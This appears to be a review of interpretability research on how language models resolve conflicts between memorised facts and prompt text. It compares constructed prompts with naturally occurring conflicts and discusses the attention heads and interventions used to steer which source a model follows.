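# Naturally occurring conflicts as controls for artificial conflict prompts in language models

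## What conflict prompts test, and why natural conflicts are needed

A conflict prompt is an input to a language model in which two sources of information support different answers to the same question. Researchers use such prompts to study how a model chooses between what it memorised in training and what it reads in the prompt. A typical example is "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) produced 62,992 prompts of this form by pairing each country with the capitals of the others.

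One of the two sources is parametric memory, which is what a model learned in training and can state without a supplied text. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The other source is the context, which is the text in the prompt. Here the context is one sentence about London, but in practice it is often a passage that a search system has fetched to help the model answer. This setup is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

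The context and the model's memory agree on most text, so they are hard to study separately. If the prompt had named Warsaw as Poland's capital, the model would answer "Warsaw", and an observer could not tell whether it had copied the word or recalled it. When the prompt says London instead, answering "London" is evidence that the model used the context, and answering "Warsaw" is evidence that it used memory. Any other city is evidence of neither.

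Which answer is right depends on the case. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of football's World Cup. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain, so a model whose training data predates that final should follow a prompt that reports the result. But a model that follows every prompt is easy to mislead, for instance by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants false information in the text the model reads. If engineers knew which internal parts of a model carry information from its memory and which carry information from the prompt, they could strengthen or weaken either set as needed.

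### How components add up to an answer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum, called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token alone. In each layer, the model's components compute something from the current sum and add the result back. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

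Attention heads move information between positions. While the model processes the last token of the Poland prompt, one head may draw information from the position of "London" and add a vector that makes "London" more likely as the next word. Another may draw information from the position of "Poland" and add a vector that makes "Warsaw" more likely. The remaining components, called multilayer perceptrons, work on only one position at a time.

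After the last layer the model compares the finished sum with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary. This yields one score per token, the logit, and a standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the finished vector is a sum, each logit is a sum as well, apart from a rescaling step that researchers usually treat as fixed. They can therefore work out how much each component contributes to the gap between two answers. If o_i is the output of component i at the last position, and u is the stored direction for a word, then

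logit(London) − logit(Warsaw) = Σ_i (u_London − u_Warsaw) · o_i

with the initial token vector counted as one of the components. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, a positive term means that the component promotes the first word over the second. Researchers call a head whose term favours the answer in the text a context head, and one whose term favours the memorised answer a memory head.

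Suppose, for example, that a context head contributes +3 to the gap, a memory head contributes −2, and everything else adds up to −0.5. The total is +0.5, which makes "London" about 1.6 times as probable as "Warsaw". Without the context head, the total falls to −2.5, and "Warsaw" becomes about twelve times as probable as "London".

That calculation assumes that the memory head still contributes −2 after the context head is removed. In other words, it assumes that the two pathways (sets of components that carry information from one source towards the output) steer the answer independently, so that changing one shifts the gap by the same amount whatever the other is doing, and changing both shifts it by the sum of the two effects. The architecture only partly guarantees this. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, as Elhage and colleagues show. But a head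 in a later layer takes in a sum that includes the earlier heads' outputs, so silencing an early head can change what a later one does. Independence therefore has to be tested for each model and kind of text.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe a related pattern in ordinary recall, where nothing contradicts the fact. They call a model's method additive when several different kinds of components each independently raise the correct answer's score, and the sum favours that answer even if no single component would have ranked it first. The contributions are summed in the same way in a conflict prompt, but they favour different answers.

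The formula captures only what a component adds directly to the final score. To find out whether the component causes the answer, researchers intervene by changing its activity while the model runs. Yu and colleagues multiply the information a head carries by a chosen factor. A factor of one leaves the head unchanged, zero silences it, and a negative factor reverses its contribution.

### The inference in doubt

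Suppose that rescaling one attention head flips the answer from "Warsaw" to "London" on many prompts of the same form. This supports the claim that the head matters on prompts of that form, but not that it governs the choice between memory and text wherever the two disagree. The prompts are unusual because the false answer appears in a short statement, with no date, source or argument, just before a question in nearly the same words. The supplied text is also always wrong and memory always right, so a component that responds to implausible statements would look the same as one that responds to disagreement with memory.

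Such a head might be inactive on ordinary text. If it only copies a city name from a sentence that matches the question, there is little for it to copy when a news article spreads the answer over two paragraphs and words it differently.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers a rival explanation, copy suppression, in which the head lowers the score of any word that has already appeared in the text. In the Poland prompt, "London" has appeared and "Warsaw" has not, so a copy-suppressing head would lower the score of "London" and could be mistaken for one that favours memorised facts. Putting the true answer into the statement would distinguish the two explanations. A head that specifically counters false statements should then leave the score of "Warsaw" unchanged, whereas a copy-suppressing head should lower it.

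The measurement is also a problem, because comparing two candidate words on heavily templated prompts isolates only one part of a task, as Chughtai and colleagues point out. Their example is a well-known experiment in which a model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Subtracting one name's score from the other's shows how the model chooses between the names, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. Similarly, the gap between "London" and "Warsaw" doesn't measure the effect of any component that raises both cities' scores equally. Those components could matter a good deal on a web page where the text doesn't establish what kind of answer should come next.

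The researchers who built the prompts recognise these limits. Yu and colleagues note that the head they single out may have other jobs and that other heads may share this one, and they decline to generalise from templated questions about capitals to arbitrary text. In their survey of the field, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) warn more broadly that findings from artificial conflicts might not transfer easily to practical use, where the disagreements come from documents returned by a search.

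Natural conflicts can serve as a control for this inference. A control matches the main case as closely as possible except in the feature under suspicion. The usual control in this field keeps the question the same but uses passages that agree. This tests whether an effect depends on conflict, but not whether it depends on the prompt being artificial, because both prompts are artificial. A naturally occurring conflict is a contradiction that exists in the world or in real text without an experimenter creating it. If the same components steer the answer there too, the artificial form of the prompt was probably not producing the result.

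If natural and constructed conflicts give different results, the reason may be hard to pin down, because the two kinds of material differ in many ways at once. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with agents, which are language models that search and use tools over many steps. For the conflicts it constructs, the conflict-free version keeps the same question and the same number of passages. For conflicts that arise while an agent works through a task, the groups with and without conflict contain different questions. The paper calls this second comparison observational because a gap between the groups may reflect the mix of tasks as well as the conflict.

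A control also has to measure whether natural and artificial conflicts use the same pathways inside the model. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tests behaviour, comparing how well models answer 27 naturally occurring conflicts and 282 synthetic ones. A model can answer two prompts equally well using different components, so matching scores would not show whether the pathways are the same.

### Where the two answers come from

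Xu and colleagues sort conflicts by where the incompatible answers are located. The Poland prompt is a context-memory conflict, in which the supplied text contradicts the model's parametric memory. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give a naturally occurring example. A passage names Matt Garman, who took up the post in June 2024, as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, while the model's memory still has Andy Jassy in that role. Here the text is right because the model's memory is out of date, but when misinformation causes the conflict, the text is wrong. Both kinds of conflict depend on what a particular model has learned, so the same passage would not conflict with the memory of a model that had learned of Garman's appointment. Researchers therefore usually ask the model the question without any passage first, and compare its answer with the text.

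In a conflict between sources, two supplied texts contradict each other. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) uses the question of how many planets astronomers have discovered outside the solar system. A search may return both current and outdated articles, whose counts will differ. This conflict does not depend on the model's memory, but if that memory agrees with one article, it contradicts the other, and the prompt also contains a context-memory conflict.

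A conflict within memory arises when the model has learned incompatible answers to the same question. It shows up when the model answers rewordings of the question differently, but it can't be seen in the prompt itself. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes it mainly to contradictory information in the training data. This kind of conflict differs most from the Poland prompt, where one answer can be copied from the prompt and the other can only be recalled. When both answers are in memory, a head that works by copying from the prompt could not choose between them, because there is nothing to copy. To construct such a conflict, an experimenter has to change what the model learns rather than edit a sentence in the prompt.

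### What makes a conflict natural

Researchers use "natural" in different senses. Liu and Roth apply it to disagreements among texts on the web, and classify conflicts between a text and the model's memory separately, even when the text is genuine. Sun and colleagues count a conflict as naturally occurring if it emerges during an agent's work, including from the model's own earlier output. It is clearer to ask three separate questions about any dataset: whether the disagreement arose without the experimenter, whether the passage was written by people rather than by a template or a language model, and whether a search system selected it.

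The Poland prompt meets none of these criteria, and neither does CounterFact, a widely used dataset of the same type. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) describes how such material is made. The experimenter starts with a stored fact, such as that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, changes Singapore to Pakistan, and uses a template to turn the altered fact into a sentence.

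A real conflict can be presented to a model in artificial text. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which made many memorised facts about local government out of date. Many of its passages are past versions of Wikipedia articles, but where no article exists, it uses a filled-in template with a date. These template passages record a real change, but they were not written as ordinary text or retrieved by a search.

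*DynamicQA* (2024) takes its passages from Wikipedia and, for facts that do not change over time, replaces the answer in the passage with a similar but false one. The conflict is therefore artificial, even though people wrote the surrounding text. The swap can also leave traces of the original answer. For example, a paragraph edited to name London as Poland's capital may still mention the Vistula, which runs through Warsaw, a line later.

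A search system can select text whose content and wording are both artificial. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) examines what happens when false passages written by a language model enter the collection that a question-answering system searches. Retrieval decides which ones reach the model that answers the question, but the researchers arranged for the passages to be false.

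DRUID, the dataset that Hagström and colleagues built, meets all three conditions with one exception. It pairs 1,329 fact-checked claims with 5,490 passages. For each claim, the researchers took the top 20 results from Google and from Bing, split the pages into paragraphs and kept those that a ranking model placed highest. The exception is one passage per claim, the fact-checker's own summary, which they took directly from the fact-checking site. Human annotators judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or left it undecided.

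Some conflicts are hard to classify as natural or artificial. WhoQA, which Liu and Roth describe, contains questions about a property, such as occupation, of people who share a name. One George Washington was the first American president and another was a jazz trombonist, so two accurate texts give different occupations. The experimenters altered neither text, but the texts conflict only when the question doesn't specify which man it is about.

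Separating these questions helps explain a failure. An invented disagreement tends to be implausible, a template tends to repeat the wording of the question, and a passage chosen by hand is sure to contain an answer, while a search result may not. Suppose a head steers a model on DynamicQA's altered snippets but has no effect on DRUID's passages. Human prose alone would be an unlikely explanation, since both datasets contain it. The difference could still come from the origin of the disagreement, the use of a search engine, or the change of task from answering questions to checking claims.

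## What constructed contradictions show about memory and context pathways

Most of the findings we can check against natural conflicts come from prompts of the Poland type. The earliest are from Yu and colleagues, who studied two families of openly released models, GPT-2 and Pythia.

They first studied the models' behaviour. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in it. The models gave the memorised capital more often when the country was common in that text, and copied the false city less often when that city was common (Beijing rather than Palikir, for example). Larger models gave the memorised capital more often, and this tendency appeared first for the most frequent countries.

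To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 attention heads, on 200 prompts. The model had followed the text on half of these and its memory on the other half. They calculated how much each head added to the gap between the two cities' scores, rescaled the most promising heads, and kept the memory head and the context head with the strongest effects. On the full set of prompts, multiplying the memory head's information by −0.7 raised the share of answers naming the false city from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share naming the true capital from 43% to 4%.

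Steering the model towards memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of answers giving the true capital only from 43% to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in newer models. But it used authoritative false statements when steering towards memory and vague ones when steering towards the text, so the prompts for the two directions were not comparable.

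Yu and colleagues also examined what the memory head writes into the running sum. Its strongest output directions correspond to geographical words, which suggests that the head supplies place names and has no general role in favouring true statements. They tested this on CounterFact, a dataset of almost 22,000 statements on many subjects, each with a true ending and a plausible false one. When they rescaled the same head by the same factor, the model gave both the true and the false answers less often and other answers more often. The best-known single-head result therefore did not carry over to a second set of constructed prompts, and at that point no one had tried it on natural text.

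### Heads that lower the score of the false word

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses prompts from CounterFact. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model may complete with "Google" or "Apple". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completed 96% of 10,000 such prompts with the false word. The first five layers hardly affected the gap between the two words' scores. In later layers, the attention heads contributed more to this gap than the multilayer perceptrons did.

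Two heads, one in each of the last two layers, made up about 70% of the total contribution against the false word. They draw mainly on the position of "Google" and lower the score of "Google", rather than fetching "Apple" from the position of "iPhone". This is copy suppression, the rival explanation from the previous section, so a head can add to the memorised answer's advantage over the false word without carrying anything from memory. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

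A year later, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results on both models but found that they depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. When the repeated sentence was replaced with a question, so that the prompt ended with "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", GPT-2 small gave the true answer on about half of the prompts without any intervention, compared with 5% for the repeated sentence. Rewording the prompt raised the share of true answers about as much as amplifying the two heads had. Much of the copying in the original experiment therefore came from the model completing a sentence that had just appeared in the prompt.

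The prompts were also uneven in subject matter. More than half of those for GPT-2 small concerned vehicles or computers, and many product names in these categories, such as "Honda Aviator", contain the true answer. Amplifying the two heads made true answers the majority only in those two categories and in telecommunications. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false word. Silencing it raised the share of true answers from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether more heads share this role in the larger model or whether their method of reading scores from intermediate layers had missed the important ones.

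### Locating heads by path patching and removing them

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, also used capitals but studied sets of attention heads. To trace the order in which information reaches the last position of the prompt, they first blocked attention from that position to one part of the prompt at a time. The content of the question arrives first. In later layers, the last position gets the memorised answer mainly from the country named in the false statement, and the contradicting answer from the false city.

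Their first method for ranking heads estimated how sensitive the output was to each one. They judged it unreliable because the estimate for one head mixes in the influence of others. Path patching isolates a single head's direct effect. To score a head's contribution to following the text, it takes three runs of the model:

1. The model reads the original prompt ("The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?"), and the researchers record the output of every head.
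2. The model reads a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder for an unknown word replaces "London". The researchers again record every head.
3. The model reads the original prompt once more. The researchers hold every head at its output from the first run, except the head under test, which receives its output from the second run.

The head's score is how much the false answer's lead over the true one shrinks from the first run to the third. If "London" leads "Warsaw" by 0.30 in probability at first and by 0.22 after the swap, the head scores 0.08. The score excludes changes in the other heads, because the swap cannot affect them. A similar procedure scores the heads that help the memorised answer.

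Jin and colleagues call their method PH3, short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing". To make a model rely on memory, they rank the heads that work against the memorised answer and set the outputs of the top few per cent to zero. To make it rely on the text, they do the same with the heads that work against the text. They choose the percentage on a separate set of examples and leave the model's parameters unchanged.

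Averaged over eight models, PH3 could raise the share of memorised answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share of answers from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%. Unlike in Yu and colleagues' experiment, steering towards memory was no harder than steering towards the text. This may be because removing several context heads takes away the competing answer, whereas strengthening one memory head leaves it in place.

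Removing the heads also changed answers on constructed prompts other than those used to find them. In LLaMA2-7B, removing heads located with questions about capitals raised the share of memorised answers about official languages from 18.8% to 73.7%, and about continents from 30.9% to 90.5%. The gains were smaller in GPT-2 XL, where the share for continents rose from 41.5% to 53.1%. PH3 also worked in GPT-2 XL after another language model had rewritten the false statements as short documents. Jin and colleagues concluded from these results that they had found universal memory and context heads. They also tried PH3 on passages from a search system, which is a harder test.

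One experiment suggests that the route to an answer depends on what the prompt contains. GPT-2 XL received two statements, one with a country's true capital and one with a false capital. The model named the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it no longer extracted the answer from the country's name and instead copied it from the true statement. Someone who saw only the output would have counted these as memorised answers.

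### Heads whose role changes with the passage

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) directly challenged the claim of universal heads. Their dataset, now known as ParaConflict, has 2,146 facts of six kinds: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters and company founders. Each fact comes in three forms. The clean form has no false statement, the second adds a one-sentence false statement, and the third adds a coherent passage that supports the falsehood with invented evidence. For the claim that Tokyo is the capital of Russia, the passage cites the Russian government's website and places the seat of government in Tokyo.

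Li and colleagues silenced attention heads one at a time, mainly in Gemma-2b with prompts about capitals, and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. They then selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a one-sentence falsehood. These are memory heads by the definition used so far, although their table labels them context heads. Two of the four had the opposite effect when a coherent passage replaced the single sentence. Removing one of them raised the false answer's probability by 0.13 after the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the passage. That head therefore favoured memory in one constructed prompt and the text in the other, even though the fact and the false answer were the same.

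The effects of removing several heads were not additive either, which is possible because the architecture does not require heads to act independently. With coherent passages, the true answer had a probability of 0.03 before any heads were removed. The most helpful single removal raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three heads raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though each of the ten removals had helped on its own.

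Their remedy, JUICE (for "Just Run Twice"), deals with the two problems separately. To choose heads, Li and colleagues rescale each head in turn on four examples that cover the different forms of conflict. They discard any head that makes the desired answer less likely in any form, and keep about five of the best. To answer a question, the model then runs twice. The first run is unaltered and only saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In the second run, the researchers scale those saved outputs by a positive or negative factor and add them to the same heads. Later heads still receive altered input in the second run, but the adjustments applied to them come from the unaltered first run.

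On Gemma-2b, JUICE raised average accuracy over the six kinds of fact from 11.3% to 75.3% when the prompt contained a one-sentence falsehood, and from 0.2% to 73.4% when it contained a coherent passage. A version with a single run reached 59.4% and 52.7%, so the second run accounts for part of the gain. JUICE can also steer the model towards the text in the prompt.

PH3 scored lower in the same comparison, at 41.1% and 42.4%, and its accuracy varied widely by type of question. When the heads were located using questions about capitals and the prompt contained coherent passages, accuracy was 88.1% for capitals and 82.7% for official languages, but 30.6% for company headquarters and zero for authors. Jin and colleagues had tested transfer only among geographical questions, which would explain why the heads looked universal. Pruning also harmed ordinary recall, with Gemma-2b's accuracy on clean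 prompts falling from 78.1% to 61.2%.

Li and colleagues add a theoretical account of why one head might serve both sources. They describe a small transformer with two layers and one head in each, which can perform two tasks perfectly: recalling a stored answer for a subject, and copying a word that appeared earlier in the text. The head in the second layer takes part in both. When a prompt calls for both tasks at once, the model gives the answer in the text if

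exp(C₁) · C₃ > exp(C₂) · C₄

and the memorised answer if the inequality points the other way. C₁ measures how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy, and C₃ how strongly it then promotes that word. C₂ and C₄ measure the same for the subject and its stored answer. The exponentials come from the function that turns attention scores into weights. In a simplified version of the model, ordinary training produces such a shared head. But a network with one head per layer has no second head to which it could assign the other task. The argument therefore shows that shared heads can arise, and leaves open how common they are in models with hundreds of heads.

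### Base and instruction-tuned models

Most of these experiments used base models, which have only learned to continue text, but companies usually deploy models after instruction tuning, which further trains them to carry out requests. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked whether instruction tuning replaces the heads that matter in a conflict or only changes their strength. They compared the base and tuned versions of three models on ParaConflict and measured context-following, the share of conflict prompts on which the model gives the answer in the text.

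| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Coherent passage, base | Coherent passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

After tuning, all three models rejected a bare false sentence far more often, but they still accepted nearly every falsehood that came with a coherent passage. Whether tuning appears to matter therefore depends on which form of prompt is used. The two prompts also end differently. The one-sentence prompt repeats the opening of the false statement for the model to complete, while the passage is followed by a question and the start of an answer. This may affect the result, although in GPT-2 small a question made copying less common, which would narrow the difference seen here.

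Pandere and colleagues ranked the heads in the base and tuned models by how much a small change in each would move the model between the two answers. They measured the overlap between the two models' lists by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of ten that share eight heads, for example, have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, whereas two random lists of ten would almost never exceed about 0.05. Only two or three heads per model switched between favouring memory and favouring the text. They conclude that tuning reweights existing heads and does not build a new pathway.

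These figures compare a base model with its tuned version on the same form of prompt. Pandere and colleagues repeated the ranking with coherent passages and again found high overlap between base and tuned models, including a perfect match for Qwen's top ten. But they did not compare the heads found using single sentences with those found using passages. The figures would be the same if Qwen used one set of ten heads for sentences and a different ten for passages, and kept both sets through tuning. The overlap of 0.60 to 0.82 is therefore not evidence that one set of heads handles different kinds of conflict, and the role reversals in Gemma-2b are a reason to doubt that one set does.

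Pandere and colleagues also silenced heads to test whether they cause the answer, which overlap between lists can't show. Silencing the five strongest context heads lowered context-following in the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama by 0.83, 0.41 and 0.31. The effects were smaller in the tuned models, which already seldom followed a bare sentence. Silencing five random heads from the same half of the network changed context-following by 0.03 or less on average, which suggests that the larger drops weren't just the result of damaging late layers. Silencing the five strongest memory heads had a much smaller effect, between 0.04 and 0.25, and in both versions of Llama it did not exceed the largest effect of a random set. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the most effective target was a memory head, but they reversed its contribution rather than removing it.

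These results rest on a narrow range of facts. The method for ranking heads requires single-token answers, which left 764 of the 2,146 facts for Llama and Qwen. Of these, 532 concern the sport an athlete plays and only 20 concern capitals. No facts about authors or company founders remained. Pandere and colleagues list a set of naturally occurring conflicts as future work.

### How far wording alone moves the result

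Fouilhé and colleagues ran the broadest test of behaviour, repeating Yu and colleagues' experiment on 31 models from four families and adding the other five kinds of fact in ParaConflict. Larger models again gave more memorised answers, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the share of memorised answers. This trend partly reflects which facts the models had memorised. Even without a false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of a single book, so they had no memorised answer to override when they repeated a false author.

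The effect of frequency was less consistent. Seventeen of the 31 models clearly favoured memory more for common countries, but in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the correlation was about zero. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store rare countries as securely as common ones. They also note that their measure, word frequency in a general collection, may not match each model's training data. Other evidence suggests that the effect persists. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), each step up in the logarithm of an entity's popularity lowered the odds of following the text by 31% to 40% in five models. This result applies to prompts that elicit the model's own answer alongside the text, for example by having the model state it first.

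Further training had no consistent effect on the share of memorised answers across the 31 models. It lowered the share by 12.7 percentage points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. In the Ministral-3 models tuned for reasoning, it lowered the share by 5 points. Tuning therefore does not always cause the shift towards memory that Pandere and colleagues saw in all three of their models.

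Small changes to the prompt had larger effects than any of these model properties. Fouilhé and colleagues tried five ways of asking for the capital after the same false statement. When asked in question-and-answer form, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised answer, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. This 95-point swing is the largest among the 31 models. The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 80 points. That figure matches a separate test on the Pythia models alone, which measured how often the model followed the text with and without extra text before the question.

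That extra text was a paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8b, adding 128 tokens of it raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. When the paragraph came before the false statement, the share was only about 41%, so length alone cannot explain the effect. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered the share, by 38.8 percentage points in the base version of Ministral-3 3B.

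A coherent passage supporting the falsehood had a more consistent effect, raising the share of answers taken from the text in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. But longer text doesn't always do this. When Jin and colleagues had their false statements rewritten as documents, LLaMA2-7B's share of memorised answers rose from 46.3% to 95.5%. If a model responds differently to a single sentence and a news article, the cause could be the evidence in the article, its length, or the distance between the claim and the question, and these can have opposite effects.

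The stated authority of a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept a false claim fixed and changed only its framing. Qwen2.5-7B accepted false claims about colours, such as that grass is purple, 90% of the time when the prompt called them definite and 14% of the time when it called them unverified rumours. To find out how the model represents this difference, they averaged its internal vectors over high-authority prompts and over low-authority prompts, then subtracted one average from the other. They used only true claims for this step, so the resulting direction could not simply encode the conflict between the prompt and the model's memory.

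Shih and colleagues then took matched pairs of false claims and exchanged the vectors' values along that direction. In Qwen, the two exchanges together moved the answers by 68% of the original gap. Complete control would give 200%, because the figure adds the effects of both exchanges, so the direction accounts for about a third of the effect of authority. The direction was derived from prompts about colours, and it transferred poorly to questions about what objects are made of. It closed 9% of the gap on those questions, compared with 57% for a direction derived from the questions themselves. Both sets of prompts used the same sentence structure.

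Ortu, Jin, Pandere, Fouilhé and their colleagues all find that the decisive contributions to the choice between memory and context come from the middle or later layers. But half of a network can contain hundreds of attention heads, so two kinds of conflict could both depend on late layers without sharing any important heads.

Few studies have measured how many attention heads two kinds of constructed conflict share. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) compares two artificial tasks in which some of the worked examples in the prompt contradict the others. In Qwen3-4B, the tasks shared ten of the top 20 late-layer heads that resolve the disagreement and four of the top 20 heads that make the model sensitive to it. The overlaps are 0.33 and 0.11 by Pandere and colleagues' measure, compared with 0.54 to 0.90 between base and tuned models for lists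 of the same length. The models and ranking methods differ, so the comparison is rough.

To attribute a difference to the natural origin of a conflict, researchers need to show that it exceeds the difference between two sorts of constructed prompt, in the same model and with the same method. An overlap of 0.3 between the top heads for a constructed prompt and those for a retrieved article, for example, would be no lower than the overlap between two artificial tasks, so it would be little evidence that artificiality matters. Likewise, if an intervention worked on capitals but failed on news reports, the failure would be little evidence of an effect of natural text, since Yu and colleagues' intervention had already failed on the constructed prompts in CounterFact. A successful transfer to natural text would be easier to interpret, because so many transfers between constructed prompts have failed.

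## How to judge whether two kinds of conflict use the same pathways

Constructed and natural conflict prompts can be similar at three levels. The model may answer both in the same way, the same components may contribute most to its answers, and changing those components may have the same effect on both. Similarity at one level doesn't guarantee similarity at the next, so a comparison has to measure each separately.

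Matching behaviour is the weakest evidence of the three, because a model can answer two kinds of prompt equally well using different components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model has to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query token. After the other, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table that it memorised in training. Seven of the ten models answered at least 99% of both kinds of prompt correctly. In six of those seven, silencing the attention heads in three of the four layers impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, while silencing the multilayer perceptrons in the same layers did the opposite.

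The same components can also matter in two kinds of conflict but have opposite effects, like the heads in Gemma-2b whose effects reversed when a coherent passage replaced a single sentence. A ranking by size of effect could put such a head near the top both times, so the two lists would agree despite the reversal. Even where the direction is the same, the effect may be much weaker in one kind of conflict, for instance because other heads take over when the first ones are silenced.

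An intervention can also have the same effect on both kinds of conflict even when the lists of components differ. If several heads do the same job, some may rank highest on one dataset and the rest on the other. Changing either group would then shift the answers on both datasets.

### How much overlap to expect

Researchers usually compare two sets of heads with the Jaccard index, the overlap measure that Pandere and colleagues applied to base and tuned models (shared heads divided by all the heads on either list). In symbols, for sets A and B:

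J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index runs from 0 to 1 and falls quickly as the sets diverge. Two sets of 20 heads that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. Two sets of 20 heads drawn at random would share 20 × 20/1,024, or about 0.4 heads, on average, because each head in one set has a 20 in 1,024 chance of being in the other. They would share three or more in fewer than one draw in a hundred, so an overlap of 13 heads is far above chance. Two sets with that overlap contain 27 different heads in total, which makes the index 13/27, or about 0.48, and seven heads in each set are not in the other.

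Those figures come from *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a study of conflicts between pictures and memory in vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. Its main dataset shows odd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. The model has to complete "The wolf is howling at the", where "moon" fits its memory and "sun" fits the picture, so the picture serves as the supplied text. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the study kept 436 examples on which the model preferred the common-sense word without the image. With the image, it preferred that word in only 27% of them.

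Ortu and colleagues then picked the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the pictured word (the context heads) and the 20 that most consistently favoured the memorised one (the memory heads). Weakening the context heads' attention to the image while strengthening the memory heads' attention to the text raised the share of examples favouring the memorised word to 74%. The reverse change lowered it to 16%. The same intervention on 100 random heads had little effect. They also checked that the model could still recognise objects when the context heads' attention to the image was cut off. Accuracy on ordinary questions about which objects a picture contains stayed at 87%, whereas removing the image altogether reduced it to 50%, the level of guessing.

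A repeat of the search on Visual CounterFact tested whether the heads were specific to one dataset. Visual CounterFact pairs objects with the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. In LLaVA-NeXT, 13 of the 20 context heads were the same on both datasets. In Gemma3-12B, which has 768 heads, 14 of the 20 were the same, a Jaccard index of 0.54. Only ten of the 20 memory heads were the same in each model.

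Ortu and colleagues interpret this overlap as a sign of a stable mechanism that transfers between datasets. But people designed the images in both datasets to contradict common knowledge, so the overlap can't show which heads would matter for an ordinary photograph of something unusual. Steering worked on both datasets, but the heads used to steer the models on Visual CounterFact were located on that same dataset, so this doesn't show that heads found on one dataset can steer the models on the other.

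The chance figure of 0.4 shared heads assumes that every head in the model was equally likely to be selected, but heads with strong preferences are mostly in the final layers. If all 20 heads in each set came from the last four layers of LLaVA-NeXT, which have 128 heads, two random sets would share about three. An overlap of 13 is still well above that, but an overlap of four or five would not be. A fair baseline should draw its random heads from the same layers as the selected heads.

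It also helps to compare the overlap between two datasets with the overlap between two halves of the same dataset, because rankings vary from sample to sample. If two halves of one image dataset shared only 14 of their top 20 heads, sharing 13 with a different dataset would be nearly the highest overlap to expect. If the two halves shared 19, the change of dataset would account for about six of the seven mismatches.

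Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the measured overlap between two models can also depend on how researchers break ties between heads with equal scores. They compared two versions of a transformer that predicts steps in formal proofs, an ordinary one and one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two lists of top ten heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke the ties, and much less when the choice was random. A fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered head first, can put the same heads on both lists whether or not the two models use them in the same way. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections between components instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to a random baseline.

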